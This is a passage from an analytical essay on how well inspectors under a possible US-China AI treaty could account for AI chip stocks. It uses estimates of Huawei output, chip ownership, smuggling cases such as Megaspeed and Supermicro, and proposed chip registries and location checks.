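| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The last figure for the Commerce Department assumes that every chip was a 910C. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs but gave no figure for the 910B.

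Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. It includes the SemiAnalysis estimate but not the Commerce Department's or Bernstein's. Those two may deserve less weight because SemiAnalysis published much more detail and the Commerce Department may have used a narrower definition. But a narrower definition doesn't explain Bernstein's estimate, which is also well below the interval. The interval seems to reflect the uncertainty that would remain if SemiAnalysis's approach were roughly right. Someone unsure which analyst to believe would need a much wider one.

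This disagreement is the closest public example of the uncertainty an auditor would face with an uncooperative country. A treaty inspectorate with only these estimates could not tell whether Huawei had made 200,000 chips or had made 800,000 and hidden 600,000 of them.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI has also estimated who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to estimate how many could have unknown owners. Of 20.2 million chips, they report 15.7 million with a named owner, 1.12 million attributed to China, and the remaining 3.36 million left for other owners.

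Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but they are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says that Google's 5 million H100e are roughly a quarter of the world total, which puts the total at about 20 million H100e. The 15.7 million can be reconstructed in the same unit. Epoch AI's 71 percent share for the five largest owners supplies most of it, and its estimates for xAI and CoreWeave supply the rest:

| Owner | Million H100e |
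|---|---|
| Five largest owners (71% of 20.2 million) | 14.34 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Total | 15.74 |

The mistake does little damage to Koopmanschap and Barten's argument, because they also measure the size of hidden data centers in H100e.

"Traced" also overstates the method, because nobody followed individual chips to their owners. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the Stanford figures. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from the company's statements that its largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and then converts each customer's share into chips.

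Some of the shares also involve a fair amount of judgment. Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from about 11 percent to 13 percent because Meta's capital spending was growing too quickly to fit the lower figure. It also assumes the largest customers pay somewhat less per chip, so it gives them 3 to 6 percent more chips than their share of revenue implies. If Nvidia's chips have a total capacity of about 12 million H100e, an error of one percentage point in a company's share of that total moves 120,000 H100e into or out of the traced group.

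Nvidia often sells chips to server makers, so it has to estimate who the final customers are. According to its annual report, it does this using purchase orders, product specifications and other sources. Epoch AI's figures for chip owners are therefore based partly on Nvidia's own estimates. They could be accurate on average without helping anyone find a particular shipment.

### From 4.5 million to one million

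Subtracting the traced chips from the total leaves about 4.5 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this could probably be traced too, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They use this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but they don't show how they get from 4.5 million to one million.

The first step might be to remove the 1.12 million H100e attributed to China. This figure consists mostly of Huawei's estimated production (about 710,000 H100e over two years) and Nvidia's official sales (about 400,000 since 2022). Epoch AI assigns these chips to Chinese customers as a group, without identifying individual owners. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American inspectors would need to know much more before they could call the chips accounted for.

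That leaves 3.36 million H100e. Epoch AI gives enough information about the other owners to test whether the remainder could fall to one million:

- Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.
- CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialized AI cloud companies in the United States and Europe combined. If "larger" refers to computing power, those 15 companies have less than 850,000 H100e.
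- "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's name for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity, made up 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power that year as in 2024, so 2025 accounts for at most three-quarters of its 12 million H100e. Fifteen percent of that is about 1.4 million.

If these groups were as large as possible and did not overlap, they would account for about 2.4 million H100e, leaving a remainder of almost exactly one million. But Epoch AI expects a large overlap, since specialized cloud companies outside the United States own many of the sovereign AI projects. If all 15 cloud companies' chips were already in the sovereign AI total, the remainder would be about 1.8 million. Adding China's chips back would bring it to nearly 3 million.

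A million is therefore possible but optimistic, and it depends on treating a customer category as a list of owners. The remainder must also include chips smuggled to China, because Epoch AI assumes that none of the largest customers diverted any. The upper end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, 1.6 million H100e, is more than a million.

Even an accurate count of untraced chips would not limit the size of a hidden cluster, because a government could order a well-known company to put some of its chips in a secret facility, and those chips would still be in the 15.7 million. The bound also leaves out chips that never entered the sales data. For example, Epoch AI does not count the processors that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own. It also does not count unsold stock, and Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of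 2025.

An untraced chip is one whose owner an outsider cannot identify from public information. Most untraced chips are probably in ordinary use at universities, smaller cloud companies, banks and other businesses that have no reason to announce what they own. Calling a chip missing would require a record of where it should be and a visit that failed to find it there.

### The floor for the whole world

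If inspectors could count every AI chip in the world without error but had only Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million H100e as their book inventory, the smallest diversion they could detect would depend on how the errors in that total are related.

If every part of the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and all the errors move together, the total has the same uncertainty as its parts:

High end: 20.2 × 1.5 = 30.3 million

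Low end: 20.2 ÷ 1.5 = 13.5 million

Smallest detectable diversion: 30.3 − 13.5 ≈ 17 million H100e

That is 83 percent of the stock. The interval is lopsided, so the ratio method is probably a better guide. It gives 1 − 13.5 ÷ 30.3, or 56 percent of the stock, which is about 11 million H100e. By either method, a large part of the world's AI computing power could disappear without producing a clear discrepancy.

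Now suppose that the total consists of 20 lines of equal size with independent errors. Each line contains 1.01 million H100e, and its interval is 0.84 million wide. Independent errors grow with the square root of the number of lines:

Smallest detectable diversion: 0.84 × √20 ≈ 3.8 million H100e

This is 19 percent of the stock. The choice of 20 lines is arbitrary, and Epoch AI's dataset had 127 records for different chips and quarters in early 2026. If those were all equal and independent, the floor would fall to about 1.5 million. But the records share many inputs. If the assumed price of an H100 is too high in one quarter, it is probably too high in the next, and Epoch AI will underestimate sales in both.

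A small amount of shared error removes most of the benefit of having more records. If ρ is the correlation between any two lines (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always move together) and n is the number of lines, the floor in millions of H100e is

16.8 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

| Correlation between errors | Floor with 20 lines | Floor with 127 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 million | 1.5 million |
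| 0.1 | 6.4 million | 5.5 million |
| 0.25 | 9.0 million | 8.5 million |
| 0.5 | 12.2 million | 11.9 million |
| 1 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |

With a correlation of 0.25, using more than six times as many records lowers the floor by only about 6 percent. To lower the floor much further, analysts would need information, such as Nvidia's actual average price, that corrects a shared assumption.

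A more realistic calculation treats each designer as one line, because Epoch AI uses different evidence for each. Epoch AI has not published an interval for Nvidia's whole stock, so the interval is assumed to have the same relative width as Google's. The table uses the usual factor of 1.5 for AMD and the remaining chips.

| Designer | Stock (million H100e) | Width of interval (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
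| Nvidia | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| Google | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Amazon (Trainium2) | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| AMD and others | 1.8 | 1.5 |

If the errors in the estimates for each designer are independent, the floor is about 4.8 million H100e. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 8.1 million. Nvidia accounts for about 80 percent of the squared error in the independent case, even though Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates, because Nvidia has so many chips that a modest percentage error exceeds the errors for all other designers combined. Doubling the width of Huawei's interval would barely change the uncertainty in the world total, but it would greatly increase the uncertainty in an estimate for China.

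Josh You of Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is less than the floor of 4.8 million.

Assuming a three-month installation delay, You also estimates that only 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then were running and the other 4 million were awaiting installation. Comparing sales with running chips would therefore show a gap about as large as the floor, even if nobody had diverted any chips.

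These floors include only errors in the book inventory, as if the physical count were perfect. No one has physically counted the chips of even one country, and a real count would add its own errors and raise the floors. An inspectorate, however, would not start from prices and profit margins. If Nvidia gave it a list of every chip shipped, the largest error in the table would shrink to the errors in that list.

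### One country's stock

An agreement would need a balance for each country. For China, a factor of 1.5 around 1.12 million H100e gives an interval from 750,000 to 1.68 million, which is about 930,000 wide. The ratio method gives a floor of about 620,000. Disagreement over Huawei's production alone covers much of the interval. Replacing Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production with Bernstein's would lower China's total to about 970,000 H100e, and replacing it with the Commerce Department's would lower the total to about 730,000.

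Other methods give much higher totals, partly because they measure different things. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its separate counts of supply and demand gave almost the same number. ChinaTalk found this somewhat encouraging but trusts the result only to within a factor of ten.

Their caution seems right, because two estimates that could each be wrong by a factor of two or more can easily agree by chance. The demand count depends heavily on one guess. ChinaTalk calculates that China needs at least 558,000 H100e for its AI work, then assumes that only 20 percent of China's total stock is in use at any moment, which gives a stock of 2.8 million. It considers anything from 10 percent, which would give 5.6 million, to 30 percent, which would give 1.9 million, plausible.

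Epoch AI's figures for China also differ by a factor of about two. In its ownership data, Chinese companies have just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its newer estimate from customs records, summarized in *AI chips*, is that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the first covers who owns the chips, leaving out smuggled ones, and the second covers where the chips went. But if both applied to a stock of 20 million H100e, they would differ by about a million H100e.

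## What known smuggling shows about undetected diversion

Estimates of China's stock of AI chips differ partly because some of the chips arrived illegally. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. No country's AI chips have yet been inspected under a treaty, so this smuggling is the best evidence of how large a diversion can grow before anyone notices.

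Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world stock. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the top of that interval is only a third of the 4.8 million H100e that could go missing undetected from a world total based on public estimates. So the evidence for smuggling comes from prosecutors, reporters and customs records, not from a gap in the world total.

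### Estimating what nobody saw

Epoch AI reaches its figure in two ways. One starts from twelve known cases in 2024 and 2025 in which chips left the legal supply chain, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of that computing power.

The model discounts these cases because some chips may not have reached China. It assumes that at least half of the Supermicro servers did, and anywhere from none to all of the chips that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting. It takes off roughly another 20 percent for inaccurate reports, then divides by the share of smuggling that it assumes comes to light. A simplified version with midpoints shows how this works:

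| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro (75% of 141,000) | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed (50% of 111,000) | 55,000 |
| Ten other cases | 30,000 |
| Total | 191,000 |
| After the discount for inaccurate reports (× 0.8) | 153,000 |
| After allowing for undetected smuggling (÷ 0.25) | 610,000 |

The full simulation gives a somewhat lower median for this route, about 530,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to have come to light. The same cases would imply a total of 1.5 million H100e smuggled if that share were 10 percent, and 190,000 if it were 80 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI was influenced by detection estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), which it thinks resemble chip smuggling more than the drug trade does. It also argues that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments.

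The comparison with tax enforcement could overstate or understate the detection rate for ch​ips. Tax authorities can audit any return, while nobody routinely checks where exported chips end up, which suggests a lower detection rate for chips. But a few big schemes probably account for most smuggled chips, and big schemes are harder to hide, so the share of smuggled chips detected may be higher than the share of smugglers caught.

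Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for the rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5 percent. The footnote probably describes the model better. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), a 90 percent interval of 10 to 60 percent has a median of 24.5 percent, while one of 10 to 80 percent has a median of 28 percent.

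The other method starts with dealers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year, then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. The method's median estimate is about 700,000 H100e over the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

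The resale figures provide a rough check on the assumed detection rate. If dealers sold 700,000 H100e, the 153,000 in known cases would be 22 percent, close to the assumed 25 percent. But the ends of the resale interval imply rates of 7 and 67 percent, so many other assumed rates would also have passed this check.

Epoch AI combines the two routes by averaging random draws from both, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging draws from such distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the errors are independent, and both routes use five of the same cases. The Financial Times also traced $1 billion of smuggled chips on the Chinese market in mid-2025,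 and some of these may have come from the same Supermicro servers.

### Earlier estimates

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000. It thought that anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. ChinaTalk used this as the starting point for an estimate of 2025. Epoch AI compares both with its own figures (90 percent intervals in brackets):

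| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | Combined: 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
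| H100e, both years | Combined: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher in chips and 47 percent higher in H100e, because it assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. All three estimates could share the same mistakes, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. Their broad agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

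CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock totaled around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

C4ADS found far less diversion in trade documents. It searched them for named Nvidia chips and found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, that is roughly 420 to 540 chips, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled.

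### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

Bloomberg compiled the closest thing to a public chip balance in December 2025, using customs records and Nvidia's site checks of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. As summarized in Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Malaysian and Indonesian records showed that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia staff visited its data centers and cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

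136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for

The missing chips are 37 percent of what Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI estimates that they amount to about 111,000 H100 equivalents, because most of them seem to be Blackwells.

Timing might explain part of the gap. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, carrying a later Bloomberg report, says that at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell model, arrived in Malaysia in November 2025. If Nvidia's staff visited before that delivery, the batch would account for up to 35 percent of the missing chips, leaving about 32,000. Counting each Blackwell as two GPUs would not explain this batch, because it cost $787 million, or about $45,000 per GPU, a plausible price for a whole chip.

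The rest could be in storage. Nvidia first said, in mid-November 2025, that all the chips were where they should be. When Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia replied that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but declined to say how many chips the warehouses held. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, longer than the two quarters Epoch AI allows for even a slow installation. Two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited also denied having any Megaspeed hardware.

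Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It says American, Malaysian and Nvidia checks found no illicit transfers (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*). On November 12, 2026, it announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The census could settle where the chips are if the law firm publishes the serial numbers and someone independent checks them.

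Governments have not reached a conclusion either. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is examining whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported hardware, and that Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that it did. Megaspeed says that Singapore closed its investigation without taking action. But The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* quotes Singapore's prime minister in late November 2026 as saying that investigators are still looking for breaches of Singaporean law.

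The United States has announced no charges against Megaspeed. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, so the company needs a license for American exports and will probably not get one. In the rule, the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

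The case suggests that noticing a problem is much easier than resolving it. Commerce's monitoring flagged suspicious activity in 2024, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed still made most of its Nvidia purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025. The November delivery came five months after Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The 50,000-chip gap was still unresolved at the time of the blacklisting, almost a year after it became public.

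A shortage is also easier to detect in a smaller account. A shortage of 111,000 H100e is hard to miss in one company's records, but it is only about 0.5 percent of the world stock. Nuclear inspectors divide plants into small balance areas for this reason.

### Real sales to a false customer

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China: a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, an employee in its Taiwan office and a contractor. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, which makes this the largest smuggling case to reach court so far. The indictment, described in Scannell (2026), *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, does not name Supermicro itself. The company says the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it is cooperating.

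A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought the servers and passed them on. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that this one customer provided about a twentieth of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro's books would still have balanced, because it had made the servers, sold them and received the money. To detect diversion, an auditor would have had to compare the servers the customer bought with those it had installed. Supermicro did send auditors to check the customer, but the indictment alleges that the defendants deceived them. The Commerce Department eventually put a hold on shipments to the customer, and the public learned of the case from the indictment long afterwards.

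The number of servers that reached China is less certain. Prosecutors claim that $510 million worth did in April and May 2025, but they also allege in the indictment that most of the customer's servers went there. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, as a court filing showed on October 9, 2026. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges. The third defendant was at large at the time of the indictment. Taiwan has also indicted nine people over illegal server exports to China, reportedly including two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

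### The dies that reached Huawei

The largest known diversion may have been of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, rather than finished chips. American rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a TSMC logic die inside, and TSMC alerted the US government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies. A RAND researcher quoted by Reuters the next month put the number at almost three million.

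Each Huawei 910C contains two logic dies, so two million dies would be enough for a million chips, or about 770,000 H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China, although defects and packaging losses would reduce the total. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, and CNAS described the company as still under investigation that June.

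TSMC had sold the dies to another customer, so its production and sales records could agree. A national balance that starts with packaged chips would not show the dies as missing from Taiwan. They would appear only later, in Huawei's output, and only if Huawei reported it honestly. This is a further reason to keep a separate account for dies and to follow them into finished products. Inspectors should not add these dies to China's total, because estimates of Huawei's production already include the chips made from them.

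### What smuggling does to China's balance

Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China has around 1.2 million H100e of legal and domestic chips, slightly more than the 1.12 million in Epoch's ownership data. The report's interval for smuggled chips is 1.31 million H100e wide, which is more than the entire legal and domestic stock. At the median estimate, about a third of China's computing power is smuggled, and at the top of the interval more than half is.

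Adding the smuggled median to the 1.12 million gives a total of 1.78 million H100e. The table shows how including smuggled chips changes the smallest detectable diversion, using the ratio method and assuming inspectors could count every chip in China without error. Where two estimates are uncertain, the table treats their errors as independent and combines the high and low sides separately.

| Basis for China's book inventory | 90% interval (million H100e) | Smallest detectable diversion (H100e) |
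|---|---|---|
| Public estimates, without smuggled chips | 0.75–1.68 | 620,000 |
| Public estimates, with smuggled chips | 1.25–2.87 | 1.0 million |
| Perfect records of legal and domestic chips, with smuggled chips | 1.41–2.72 | 860,000 |

Perfect records of every legal import and every chip Huawei made would therefore lower the floor by only about 14 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about chips that entered the country without a record.

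These chips would make China's first declaration under an agreement hard to verify. Suppose China declared all its legal and domestic chips, plus 290,000 H100e of smuggled ones. Inspectors could not tell from the published estimates that this was too low, even if the true smuggled total was 1.6 million H100e and China was keeping 1.3 million off its register. An honest government might not know the total either, because private dealers handled most of the trade and their customers had little reason to tell anyone.

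Records from other countries could help, since a chip smuggled into China is missing somewhere else. If inspectors counted the chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other trading hubs, the shortfall against those records would give a rough upper limit on how many had reached China through them. The inspectors might also find that some supposedly smuggled chips had never left.

### How much this says about a treaty

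Many of the allegations are unproven, and the total depends heavily on two cases. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, the simplified calculation above would give about 435,000 H100e instead of 610,000, which is still several times larger than any single known scheme.

Some chips also never reached China. The owner of a company called Hao Global agreed to buy over 7,000 GPUs from Lenovo, according to The Wire China, but Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 believed to have arrived. The difference matters more for estimating China's stock than for judging how well a monitoring system works, because a chip moved from its declared owner to an unknown warehouse has been diverted wherever it ends up.

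More seriously, export controls are a poor model of treaty inspection. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the Commerce Department's annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million. In 2025 CNAS was still recommending that exporters be required to notify the department when restricted chips changed hands abroad. Without such a rule, nobody could keep a book inventory of exported chips to compare with a count.

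Under this system, even good serial-number records trace hardware only to the first customer. After reports that Blackwell servers had turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte matched their serial numbers to a shipment it had sent to a Malaysian buyer in late 2025. It could not say how they had reached China, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*.

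Senior officials and other agencies can also delay enforcement. People familiar with the Megaspeed case told Bloomberg that Commerce staff had to route all requests to Nvidia through a senior official or get his approval, and that Commerce's work stalled after the Justice Department asked it to pause in late 2025. Commerce says it follows the rules in all its enforcement. If these accounts are right, part of the delay was unrelated to the quality of the records, and a treaty inspectorate could face similar pressure.

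The smuggling figures probably overstate what a competent inspectorate would miss if its opponents were private smugglers. A government that wanted to break an agreement would be a harder opponent because it could use its own customs service and choose which records to keep. If it were diverting chips for its own use, it also would not need to advertise for buyers, and dealers' advertisements are the source of much of what outsiders know about smuggled chips.

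## How far better records could lower the floor

The smallest detectable diversion is 3.29 times sigma, so making the accounts ten times as accurate would cut this floor to a tenth. The table shows the effect for a world stock of 20.2 million H100e and for a country with a million chips.

| Sigma, as a share of the stock | Floor for the world (H100e) | Floor for a country with a million chips | Accounts of similar accuracy |
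|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 million | 329,000 | Public estimates of the world stock (about 7%) |
| 1% | 665,000 | 32,900 | Nuclear reprocessing plants (1%) |
| 0.1% | 66,000 | 3,290 | Uranium enrichment plants (0.2%) |
| 0.01% | 6,600 | 329 | None yet |

The invented country, with its government's cooperation and a careful count, had a sigma of 1.9 percent, just short of the second row. Reducing sigma further takes several measures at once, because each one corrects only some lines of the balance.

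### Serial numbers and a chip registry

Manufacturers already put serial numbers on their chips and servers. A chip registry would collect those numbers and require every later owner to report each transfer. The record would then continue past the first customer, which is where it stopped for the Gigabyte servers that turned up in Shanghai.

A registry would let inspectors match chips by serial number instead of only comparing totals. If a country's books list a million chips and inspectors find a million, the totals agree even if 5,000 registered chips are missing and 5,000 unregistered ones are in their place. Matching the serial numbers one by one would reveal both groups.

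How low the floor could go depends on how often the entries are wrong. Suppose that 1 percent of a million entries are out of date because the owner scrapped or moved a chip and forgot to report it. Even in an honest country, inspectors would fail to find about 10,000 chips. If the mistakes are independent, chance would change that figure by only about 100 in either direction:

√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 100

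Inspectors who knew the error rate exactly could therefore detect the loss of about 330 chips. In practice they would have to estimate the rate from experience, and if that estimate has a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point, sigma is about 1,000 chips and the floor is about 3,300 (third row of the table). A registry with some errors could still be good enough if inspectors know its error rate precisely.

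They could also investigate the 10,000 missing chips individually, because each would have a last known owner, address and date, whereas a gap between two totals doesn't show which chips are missing.

An owner could hide the diversion of a registered chip by moving its label to a broken chip or a dummy, so inspectors would need to check an identity stored in the chip's circuits as well as the number on the outside. They also couldn't use the registry to detect the diversion of a chip that was never recorded in it.

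### Following new chips from the factory

The second weakness need not apply to new chips. Under the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, monitors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility. Governments would deny transfers out of the system by default, and any plant that could not be monitored would stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today. If it failed, governments could halt all production, since so few plants are involved.

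They expect tracking to keep working even if fewer chips become enough for a violation, although stealing that many in transit would be easier. A secret chip plant is a more distant worry because they think nobody could currently build one that makes frontier AI chips. If that changed, they think the plant would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

But they assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These omissions matter a lot here because halting an uncooperative country's chip plant is technically simple but politically very hard.

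Even perfect tracking of new chips would have a limited effect at first. In the invented country's balance, it would remove the errors in production, imports and exports, and also in storage if every chip in a warehouse were new. Sigma would then fall from about 19,200 chips to 13,400, and the floor from 63,000 to 44,000. The remaining uncertainty comes from the opening stock and scrap, which consist mostly of chips made before tracking began.

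### Counting the memory as well

Inspectors can check a packaging plant's reported output against the parts it buys from other companies. High-bandwidth memory is the best candidate, because each type of AI chip carries a fixed number of memory stacks. Nvidia's H200 has six and its B200 has eight.

Take an invented plant that makes only eight-stack chips. Memory makers' invoices list 4 million stacks delivered during the year, inspectors find 160,000 more in the storeroom at the end of the year than at the start, and the plant normally ruins 2 percent of the chips it packages:

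Expected output = (4,000,000 − 160,000) ÷ 8 × 0.98 = 470,400 chips

The plant reports 450,000, so 20,400 chips seem to be missing. Whether that is suspicious depends on the errors:

| Source of error | Size | Error in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chips ruined in packaging | 1 percentage point | 4,800 |
| Stacks in the storeroom | 40,000 stacks | 4,900 |
| Stacks delivered | 4,000 stacks | 490 |
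| Combined, if independent | | 6,900 |

The gap is almost three sigma, well above the alarm threshold of about 11,300 chips. This check would reliably detect hidden output of about 22,600 chips or more, which is 5 percent of production. It is much less accurate than the plant's own shipping count should be, but it is useful because the plant would need the memory maker's help to falsify it.

The same method works for other scarce parts and services, such as the silicon base on which a packaging plant mounts the logic and memory. Each comparison adds another company that would have to join the deception. But every comparison depends on knowing which chips the plant made, because the 3.84 million memory stacks it used would be enough for 480,000 eight-stack chips or 640,000 six-stack ones, before losses. And if a country has its own memory maker and packaging plant, its government could order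 both to falsify their records.

### Asking a chip where it is

A registry records where a chip should be, and location verification tries to establish remotely where it actually is by timing its replies to a server. The server, at a known address, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km from the server for each millisecond of the round trip.

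If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 800 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The more serious attack is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device in Kuala Lumpur. That device could then reply in place of the chip, wherever in the world the chip is.

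Timing replies from a few servers can usually establish a chip's country or region, but not its building. That would be enough for many export-control cases, but a government could probably move chips from a declared data center to a secret one 50 km away undetected.

Chips that don't reply are a further difficulty, because they could be in a warehouse, under repair, or in a secret cluster with no internet connection. If 20,000 of a country's million chips don't reply on an ordinary day, 5,000 more might not stand out. Most servers come back from repair within weeks and diverted ones do not, so inspectors could look for chips that had not replied for three months.

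### What American rules require so far

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that export-control officials had no reliable way to learn where chips were in use. It argued that features for verifying a chip's location could deter smuggling as well as detect it.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 and still a bill in 2026, would require location checks for export-controlled AI chips. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says software could run these checks on existing hardware, because modern AI chips can already prove their configuration to a remote computer. It adds that the software could not read what the chips were computing. Companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

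That last feature makes the bill easier for companies to accept but less useful for accounting. Inspectors drawing up a balance need to know about every chip a company cannot find, including those it still hopes to find. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia maintained that the hardware was where it should be, while outsiders counted 50,000 GPUs as missing. A company in that position would have had no confirmed diversion to report.

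Commerce Department rules depend mostly on licenses, declared end users and exporters' checks on their customers. A January 2026 rule opened the way for case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States first tests the chips to confirm what they can do. The test would also be a convenient time to record the chips' serial numbers for a registry, but the rule does not require chips to report their location afterwards.

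Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software to help customers monitor their chips, including their location. This could help a cloud company detect whether its own staff are stealing servers, but a smuggler would not install it. An agreement would have to make such software compulsory and treat a long gap in reporting as a reason to visit the site.

### Electricity and site visits

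A data center's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about one kilowatt per H100e, a site with a 50-megawatt supply could run about 50,000 H100s. An operator who claimed to be running 100,000 there would be exaggerating, perhaps to hide that 50,000 had gone elsewhere.

Electricity use is a poor guide to small shortages. Removing 2,500 of the 50,000 chips would lower power consumption by at most 2.5 megawatts, and an ordinary change in workload could lower it by as much. An operator could also keep the meter reading steady by running other equipment.

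Inspectors would still need to visit, but would not have to read every serial number. In a registry of a million chips with 3,290 missing at random, checking 910 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, provided inspectors can tell a diverted chip from an ordinary mistake in the records.

### The opening declaration

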